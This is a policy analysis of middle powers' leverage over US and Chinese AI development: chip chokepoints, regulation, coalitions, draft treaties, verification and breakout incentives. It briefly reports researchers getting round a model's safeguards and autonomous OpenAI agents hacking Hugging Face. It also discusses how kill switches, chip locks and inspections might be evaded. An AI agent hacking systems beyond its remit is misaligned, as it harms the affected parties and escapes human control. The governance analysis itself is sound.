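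The order named only the two new models, but not everyone had access to the older preview either. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it.

Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the countries in the June 2 expansion. Nobody can make an advanced AI chip without machines, chemicals or memory from these three, but the order made no exception for them. There is also no public sign that foreign pressure ended the order. The government had issued it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter to block that technique and promised the government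 early access to future models, rapid warnings of misuse, and computing power for joint research.

The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available, and its tests showed that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The order also hit American customers, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. But if companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could apply only to foreigners and would be easier to maintain. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, so the problem extended beyond Anthropic.

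### Chipmaking machines, factories and materials

ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines gives the Netherlands the best-known chokepoint. At Washington's urging, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping these machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for some less advanced ones. No government has withheld chipmaking equipment from the United States.

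A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would take effect slowly, because existing chips would keep running and factories in Taiwan would keep making more with the machines they have. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would disrupt production sooner. Halting deliveries of finished chips would have the fastest effect. At recent growth rates, a year without new chips would leave the world with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have. But Taiwan and South Korea would lose some of their biggest customers, and both rely on the United States for protection. US allies have another reason not to halt deliveries, which is that China makes some of its own chips and would lose less than America.

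Nobody could replace ASML quickly. The company took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet light into a commercial product, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but had not yet made working chips with it. The United States could retaliate at once, however. ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, and the United States claims control under its export law over some foreign goods made with American technology. Brookings expects Washington to respond to even a cautious middle-power project by threatening licence conditions on chips, stricter cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or weaker security ties.

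Japan has a similar hold on photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* names three Japanese firms that together dominate the supply. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running and found other suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new government in Seoul offered a settlement, but the controls had already given Japan's customers a lasting reason to buy elsewhere.

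China has had the clearest success in using leverage against the United States. *Pax Silica*, from HIIA, a Hungarian institute of international affairs, says that China mined 69.2% of the world's rare earths in 2024 and used this position to force compromises on American tariffs. China could do this partly because its economy, unlike the Netherlands', was large enough to withstand retaliation.

Washington responded by forming Pax Silica, a group of countries intended to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. Several of the states best placed to restrict American supplies have joined. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the members, with Taiwan and the EU only as guests, though HIIA's list omits the Netherlands. Elcano adds that the United States prefers to deal with the Dutch separately because a divided Europe is easier to manage. CEPA's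 *Pax Silica* criticises the group's vague commitments and unclear membership criteria.

Middle powers also have some leverage over China. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of China's silicon. Chinese chipmakers would struggle without it, although Beijing could respond by withholding rare earths.

### Markets and regulation

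The EU has used its large market to regulate American AI companies directly. Under its AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must normally assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue for breaches.

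The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a foreign limit on American frontier developers, but it binds companies, not the US government. It exempts military and national security uses, and a company can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. Apple and Meta have both delayed AI products there. American companies would find it hard to replace such a rich market, but while compute is scarce, they can sell much of their capacity to customers elsewhere.

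Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. If that's right, control over market access gives other states leverage over the rule-writers themselves, because it affects the firms' revenue without requiring Washington to sign anything.

Governments are also large customers. Brookings notes that EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, around 200 times the public money behind the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". These authorities could refuse to buy AI from companies that don't accept independent testing. But most of the €2 trillion is spent on things other than AI, and trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers.

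The United States has already shown how it might respond to such measures. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on, and restrict chip exports to, countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. A government that depends on American chips would have to weigh its rules against the risk of losing that supply.

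### Energy and data-centre sites

Training and running AI take a great deal of electricity, which gives leverage to states that can supply power and land quickly. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar also offer investment. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* lists energy and abundant capital as the two Gulf states' main contributions to the Pax Silica group.

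A host government could cut the power to an American data centre or seize its chips, but none has done so. A government could probably do this only once, because Washington would stop further chip shipments and companies would build elsewhere. A new data centre takes perhaps one to three years to build, and many countries compete to host them. Most of the world's compute is already inside the United States, though foreign sites would matter more if American power grids could no longer keep up with demand.

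Some European writers want to offer American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks in return for access to frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra, in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), attacks this idea as a recipe for "further capture". She reasonably points out that a host makes its concessions before construction, while the American supplier can change the terms of access afterwards.

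### Talent and testing

American laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, as the order against Anthropic's foreign staff showed. Their home countries can try to attract them back with money and interesting work, but democracies can't order them to return. That makes talent hard to use as a threat. Drawing away enough people to affect a laboratory would take years, and the United States could respond with higher pay or easier visas.

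Britain has more leverage than most of these states. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although Google has owned it since 2014. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic gave the institute access voluntarily and could withdraw it, but companies that did so would lose useful expertise. Astralis Foundation, the charity behind *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, is offering around $10 million for work on such roles, including neutral verification of agreements. Neutral verification may be the most useful form of leverage for a safety treaty, since the United States and China might each accept inspectors from a third country more readily than from the other.

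### Choosing between American and Chinese suppliers

Almost any country can pressure one leading AI power by threatening to buy from the other. The United Arab Emirates has profited most from doing this. In 2024 its AI company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems and secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, and the US government later approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to it. But G42 gave up much of its bargaining position by switching, because returning to Chinese suppliers would now be expensive.

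The threat to switch to Chinese suppliers is more credible for models than for chips. China's best open-weight models are close to the frontier, and nobody can take back a copy that a user has downloaded. But Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia as a global supplier, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American export law.

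China could also stop releasing its best models openly. A country that relied on them would keep the old versions but receive no new ones. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's chance to shape how AI spreads as "narrow—and likely diminishing", so customers may gain bargaining power over time.

Forethought proposes that democratic middle powers side with the United States rather than stay neutral. It argues that the United States needs allies to be sure of beating China, so they should help it and demand lasting access to frontier AI and new military technology in return. This bargain has the same commitment problem as payments to a laggard, because once the United States had won with its allies' help, it would no longer need them. The proposal would also use the allies' leverage to speed up American AI development, so a government that wants both access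 and restraint may have to decide which matters more.

### How the lead and the pace of progress change bargaining power

Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment base four scenarios on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap or open alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium".

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Likely effect on bargaining power |
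|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The leader restricts the best systems, and only states it can't do without can bargain for them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The leader can still ration access, but others have time to make themselves indispensable |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Losing one supplier does little harm, but states that adapt slowly fall behind |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Buyers can choose among suppliers, so threats to cut them off have little force |

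Chokepoint World could arise only if extra compute kept producing large gains, American laboratories stopped rivals from copying their models, and export controls held. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the June restrictions show its beginnings. They advise middle powers to seek supply-chain chokepoints because these are useful in almost every scenario, and most useful when AI most threatens a country's standing. But that is also when the United States would have the most reason to punish a supplier or build a replacement.

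*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if progress is fast, the leader's advantage can only grow once AI has automated most AI research. If so, middle powers would have to use any leverage before that point. By contrast, Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, includes a scenario in which capable models become much cheaper, as drugs do after their patents expire.

The current lead of a few months looks more like the two scenarios with a small gap, though the real gap could be larger if some models are being held back for security reasons. A small gap is good for buyers but makes a safety agreement harder to design, because if many states could soon build a model as dangerous as the best American one, the agreement would have to bind all of them.

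### Attempts to act together

Most international AI initiatives include far more states than any bargain over chips could, but they ask much less of them.

| Initiative | What it provides | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Voluntary declarations | Refused to sign in Paris, 2025 | Did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, 2024 |
| UN scientific panel | Reports by 40 experts | Voted against the appointments | Supports it |
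| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion open to every UN member | Opposes global governance of AI | Supports it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation and help with access to AI, as China proposes | Not involved | Sponsor |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Legal duties on human rights, with an exemption for national security | Signed in 2024 but has not ratified | Has not signed |
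| Manchester Compact | Principles, not yet negotiated | No text to sign yet | No text to sign yet |

None of these has put a binding limit on the frontier models or compute of either leading power. At the Paris AI summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration, partly because it thought the text had too little on national security. Both leading powers endorsed the February 2026 New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary measures.

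The General Assembly created the **UN panel and dialogue** by consensus in August 2025. The panel can summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The next month, a senior White House official told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026, the assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The vote showed that the United States was isolated, but also that its isolation had few consequences for it.

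Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China has suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China offers developing countries a larger voice and help with using AI, which many of them want more than limits on training. The organisation might give them some influence over China if China valued their membership. But a body that China founds and hosts would be unlikely to restrict Chinese laboratories.

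Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for the Manchester Compact on November 30, 2026. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 has an advantage over a club of middle powers because it includes both leading AI powers. But it works by consensus, so either power could weaken or block the text. The proposal would become more demanding if "independent checks" came to mean inspections that a government could not refuse.

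### Stronger together, or already too dependent?

Chatham House, a British think tank, is optimistic about cooperation among middle powers. Its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. Another of its papers, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), draws the same lesson from earlier cyber crises.

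Brookings gives the most detailed plan, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool money, computing power and industrial data, and members would gain access in proportion to what they contributed. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate or block decisions alone. Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, and recommends the aircraft maker Airbus as a model because it had a budget, a product and committed customers. Europe's cloud project Gaia-X had none of these and never produced a serious rival to the American companies.

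The plan's figures show how far the coalition would have to go. Noetra intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American permission. The EU has offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven gigafactories, and the first should open around mid-2028. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the analyst estimates that allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of what the five companies may spend.

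The columnist Gideon Rachman writes in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent", and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The June order supports his point. Elbridge Colby, a senior US defence official, argued in July that middle powers lack a coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. Colby has an interest in discouraging a middle-power coalition, but the separate American dealings with the Netherlands support his point about division.

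The optimists make a stronger case that other states can preserve their own choices than that they can restrain the leaders. Shared purchasing and open models could make the next cut-off less harmful, even if the coalition never reached the frontier. But Brookings advises against using Europe's and Asia's chokepoints to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation its plan is meant to avoid. Its coalition would therefore improve members' outside options without forcing the United States to accept a limit.

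Using a chokepoint to demand restraint would require a different kind of coalition. If the Netherlands alone withheld chipmaking machines, it would bear most of the retaliation, while every country would share the benefit of safer AI. Its partners would have to promise in advance to cover its losses and to impose restrictions of their own. The coalition would also need to ask for something the United States could grant without falling behind China, such as inspections of both countries.

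## How draft AI agreements assign duties, payments and enforcement

Researchers, not governments, have written the most detailed drafts of AI agreements. These drafts show which duties, payments and penalties their designers think an agreement would need, but not what the United States or China would accept.

### A common limit that falls on the leaders

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets the same limits for every party. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must let the treaty's technical body review its training code and data, and it may use only approved techniques. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored site. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these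 chips.

The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. A group that size could reach 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger groups are much faster:

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
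| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. Most notable models come from the United States and China, so most other countries would not have to stop anything they were doing. They would also have few chips to register, while those two countries would have to open most of the world's compute to inspection.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for smaller training runs. This duty is even more concentrated, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview them and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The draft restricts work on better AI chips and chipmaking too, so the Netherlands,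 Taiwan and South Korea would lose some of the progress that gives them leverage.

### What states get for joining, and what happens if they refuse

The draft offers the United States no payment. In return for restraint, the United States gets matching restraint from China, a veto, and the right to all the information that the technical body collects. China has the same right to information, but other parties do not. American companies would keep their data centres and could go on running existing models, so the United States would still lead in the compute available to run them. Scher and colleagues concede, however, that the United States would give up its technological lead.

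Keeping the chips is less reassuring for China. If the agreement collapsed, the country with the most chips could resume training on the largest scale. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay any new attempt by a decade or more, but it would also end the benefits of today's AI, so the draft leaves them in place. The council could cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling.

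For other states, the main reward is permission to own AI chips. Parties could normally buy them, while the draft presumes that sales to outsiders will be refused. The draft has no fund for poorer countries, but it doesn't charge them either, because the leading states on the council pay the whole budget and control the agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the danger of superintelligence, has the leading states share both the cost and the control. It charges every party on a scale derived from the UN's and lets a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection.

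A state that refuses to join could face trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, any party could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The same applies to a party that breaks the rules. A party may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

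These threats might work against a state with a few thousand chips. But to leave, the United States would have to surrender most of the world's AI compute, and no one could force that surrender without risking war with a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions failed to stop even North Korea. They suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, but leave them out of the draft. As the draft stands, the main thing keeping either country in the agreement would be fear that the other would start racing again.

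The draft is also less strict about running models than about training them. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if a model with that capability already existed, an agreement would have to control its use as well. The hacking of Hugging Face by autonomous OpenAI agents in July 2026 makes it harder to justify leaving existing models outside the limits. Controlling use would require more intrusive inspections, again mainly in the two leading countries.

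### Shares in a joint project

MacAskill's plan for a joint project to build AGI, published by Forethought, relies more on rewards. Its training limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and what a country receives depends on its status:

| Status | Duties | What the country receives |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Contribute to the project, and train above the limit only with its permission | Profits in proportion to investment, a say in decisions, the right to buy the best chips, and the benefits in the next row |
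| Non-member in good standing | Stay below the limit unless permitted, and don't attack members | Cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products, part of the equity, and a pledge that members won't use AI against its sovereignty |
| Any other country | None agreed | No AI-related trade with members |

The duty on the United States is lighter than it looks because, although its companies would stop training their largest models independently, the project would hire one or more of them and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up development, but in return he wants the project to have a large enough lead that it can slow down or pause at crucial points.

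The main payment to non-members is 10% of the equity. Half of it goes in equal shares to every country in good standing, and half goes by population. If about 185 countries qualified, China and India would each receive around 1% of the equity, and a country of five million people about 0.03%. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, that would be $7 a person in China and India and $60 a person in the small country. This is a good offer for a country with no frontier laboratory but a poor one for China, which would have to stop its own frontier training. China could buy a larger share as a member, but not enough to control the project.

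Losing AI trade would be a severe penalty if most goods came to depend on AI. But members would also lose their trade with the excluded country, and China could respond by withholding rare earths. Whether a country is in good standing is also a political judgement, since it is one of the major decisions the United States can block.

The pledge on sovereignty may matter more to weaker states than the money. Aarne and Petrie distinguish it from a *balance-of-power guarantee*, which would stop any state from getting far ahead. Leading states prefer to promise respect for sovereignty because it lets them keep their advantage. But AI may produce weapons that nobody can foresee, and by the time it does, weaker states may be too far behind to enforce the pledge. Ukraine's security assurances had a similar weakness. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that lagging states may push for a balance-of-power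 guarantee while they still have leverage.

### Could the United States seize the project?

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States. To protect against a US takeover, MacAskill proposes kill switches in the data centres and encryption keys divided among the founders. Neither appears in the draft treaty printed with the plan.

The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to the kill switches, but the plan doesn't say whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, any founder could stop the project or threaten to. If all nine had to agree, the United States could prevent a shutdown. Letting any four of the eight founders other than the United States act together would avoid both problems.

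The host country would still guard the buildings and control their cables, so it could block a shutdown signal. A licence that expires would be harder to defeat, because the chips would stop unless the founders renewed it. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar system in which states must regularly approve the software on each chip, for example every three months. The licences would have to last a much shorter time to stop a fast takeover, and this would increase the risk of accidental shutdowns.

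Split keys would protect the model's weights, which the project could unlock only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. This protects a stored copy well, but a model must be decrypted, at least inside the chip, before it can run. Once the founders approved its use, the model would run in American data centres, on chips that American companies had probably designed.

Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of new chips, such as one in every thousand. That would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single altered chip, and stealing a model might require tampering with only one device. American engineers could also try to rebuild the model elsewhere, since they would know how they had built it.

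With time to prepare, the United States could probably defeat these protections. They could still be useful if they forced it to act openly and delayed it by several weeks. The other founders would have the other half of the data centres and several chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and the delay would give them a chance to use both.

### Certification, shared access and a joint laboratory

Other proposals leave development to existing companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a certification scheme that would restrict trade with countries that fail an audit of their AI regulation. Its design borrows from the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

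The Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, has audited a dominant state. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating on four of its forty standards, including the one on identifying who owns a company, but didn't place the country on its public list of those with serious weaknesses. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. An audit can give reformers in a powerful country a useful argument, but the audit is much weaker if other states won't impose the penalty.

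*Benefit sharing* means giving other states part of the money or access that advanced AI produces. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can withdraw access. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state could send a model to secure chips in other countries, which could use it privately but not copy its weights or remove its safeguards. Because the leading state could not take the model back, weaker states would have a lasting reward for accepting limits, but the leading state would lose a way to punish them if they later broke the agreement.

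Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two leading AI powers share a laboratory. It would combine leading American and Chinese companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. Each country would receive its own version of the same model and roughly half of the *inference compute*, the computing power that runs finished models.

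Goldstein and Salib argue that stopping development would deprive both countries of the civilian benefits of AI, while copying a model costs almost nothing. But either country could share an inferior model and keep a better one. If a joint laboratory had the best researchers and the most compute, a secret rival project would struggle to overtake it. The two countries would still need a way to check that neither was diverting chips and ideas to its own project.

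Of these proposals, the equal split would require the United States to give up the most. If the two countries divided all their compute equally, the United States would lose about 43% of its share, according to Epoch AI's figures. It would give up less if they divided only inference compute, but the US government has recently tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. Goldstein and Salib mainly reply that the loser of an AI race could face annihilation, but this argument is less persuasive to a government that expects to win.

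### What each side could check

Every limit in these proposals depends on *verification*, which is how one state confirms that another is complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six methods. Three use equipment: security features built into AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

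Of the six, intelligence is the easiest for a state to use without the other's help. It favours large states, although smaller ones can buy satellite images. Scher and colleagues think satellites can find data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalent chips by their size, heat and power lines. Satellites are less reliable for finding a site with 1,000 chips, which could pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. An image also can't show whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. A weaker state could therefore check whether the United States had declared its largest data centres, but not what they were doing.

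The same inspection rules can affect countries differently. The MIRI draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site after the council approves a visit, and allows 20 such visits to each country a year. Twenty visits might cover every data centre in a small country but only a small fraction of those in the United States.

Inspection also carries different risks for the leader and the follower. The leader could reveal the code, data and models that its rival most wants to copy, while the follower could reveal how far behind it is and where it keeps its chips, which an enemy could then attack. Both could expose military secrets. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may see this as unfair.

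Some checks would reveal much less because inspectors would not need to examine the code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors would need to check the cables to confirm this layout.

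Most of the technical methods were not ready when these studies appeared. Scher and Thiergart expected them to need years of research but thought visits to data centres could often replace them. Baker and colleagues found that states could probably evade the equipment-based methods until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin sooner, although no one knows how well they would work against a determined government.

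### When breaking out would pay

A *breakout* is an attempt to build a banned system before other states can respond. Aarne and Petrie model when it would be worthwhile. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If W is the value of winning, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the state that breaks out would win if there were no catastrophe, then cooperation is better when

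W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

In one example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so a state will comply if its chance of winning is below 74%. If two states are equal, fast detection would keep each one's chance of winning near 50%.

A leader may start with a much better chance of winning. If the United States expected to win 80% of the time, racing would be worth 1.08 to it, so it would refuse an equal agreement. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if others offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08. The follower would have good reason to offer them, because racing would be worth only 0.27 to it. These figures probably make cooperation look too easy, because they value defeat by a rival at 0, the same as human extinction, and most governments would prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% limit in the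 first example would fall to about 68%.

Hardware could make a breakout less worthwhile by reducing q. Chips that report their activity would help others respond sooner. Chips that block banned training would go further, because a state would have to defeat the locks or make new chips before it could race.

Locks can also make an agreement less stable. If one state secretly found a flaw in the locks, it could unlock its own chips while its rivals' chips remained locked. China would have particular reason to worry about such flaws if American companies designed the chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, because the other side could start racing as soon as it detected a breach. The exception would be a breakout that succeeded within hours.

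The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires countries to track down existing chips, even though these would soon make up a small share of the world's compute. At the recent growth rate, today's chips would account for only about 9% after two years, so monitoring features added only to new chips would quickly cover most compute. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, not on their share of the total.

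### Would the leader pay for everyone else's gain?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should not accept binding limits on its AI industry. They expect rivals to use those limits to catch up or move ahead, and authoritarian governments to break their promises. They also doubt that countries would give inspectors the access to models, data and code that effective checks would require.

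Critics have a point that the burden would fall on the United States. The MIRI draft would end the American lead in models, and an equal split of inference compute would end much of the American advantage in using them. MacAskill's plan largely avoids this objection because the United States would keep a majority of the votes and gain foreign money, talent and secure chip supplies. But it does so by allowing American development to continue and even accelerate.

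Scher and colleagues reply that the United States would be protecting itself, because superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. This argument depends on the government sharing their view of the risk, and they acknowledge that neither leading power was worried enough to agree to a halt in mid-2025. They agree with McBride and Thierer that the United States would achieve little by holding back alone, and they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

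They also describe how the two countries could reach a full agreement in stages. The first stages include joint declarations, secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports on data centres, and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits come later. The dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 fit the early stages, but neither government has announced the reports or the advance notice. Such steps would give each side some evidence of the other's honesty before it had to give up anything important.

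Verification could also benefit the leader. Baker and colleagues suggest that if foreign buyers could prove how they used American chips, Washington could replace some broad export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

Access is a harder problem. Anthropic lets a British government institute test its models, but under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs inside American data centres. Until confidential verification methods are reliable, an American president would have to accept such access to get the same in China.
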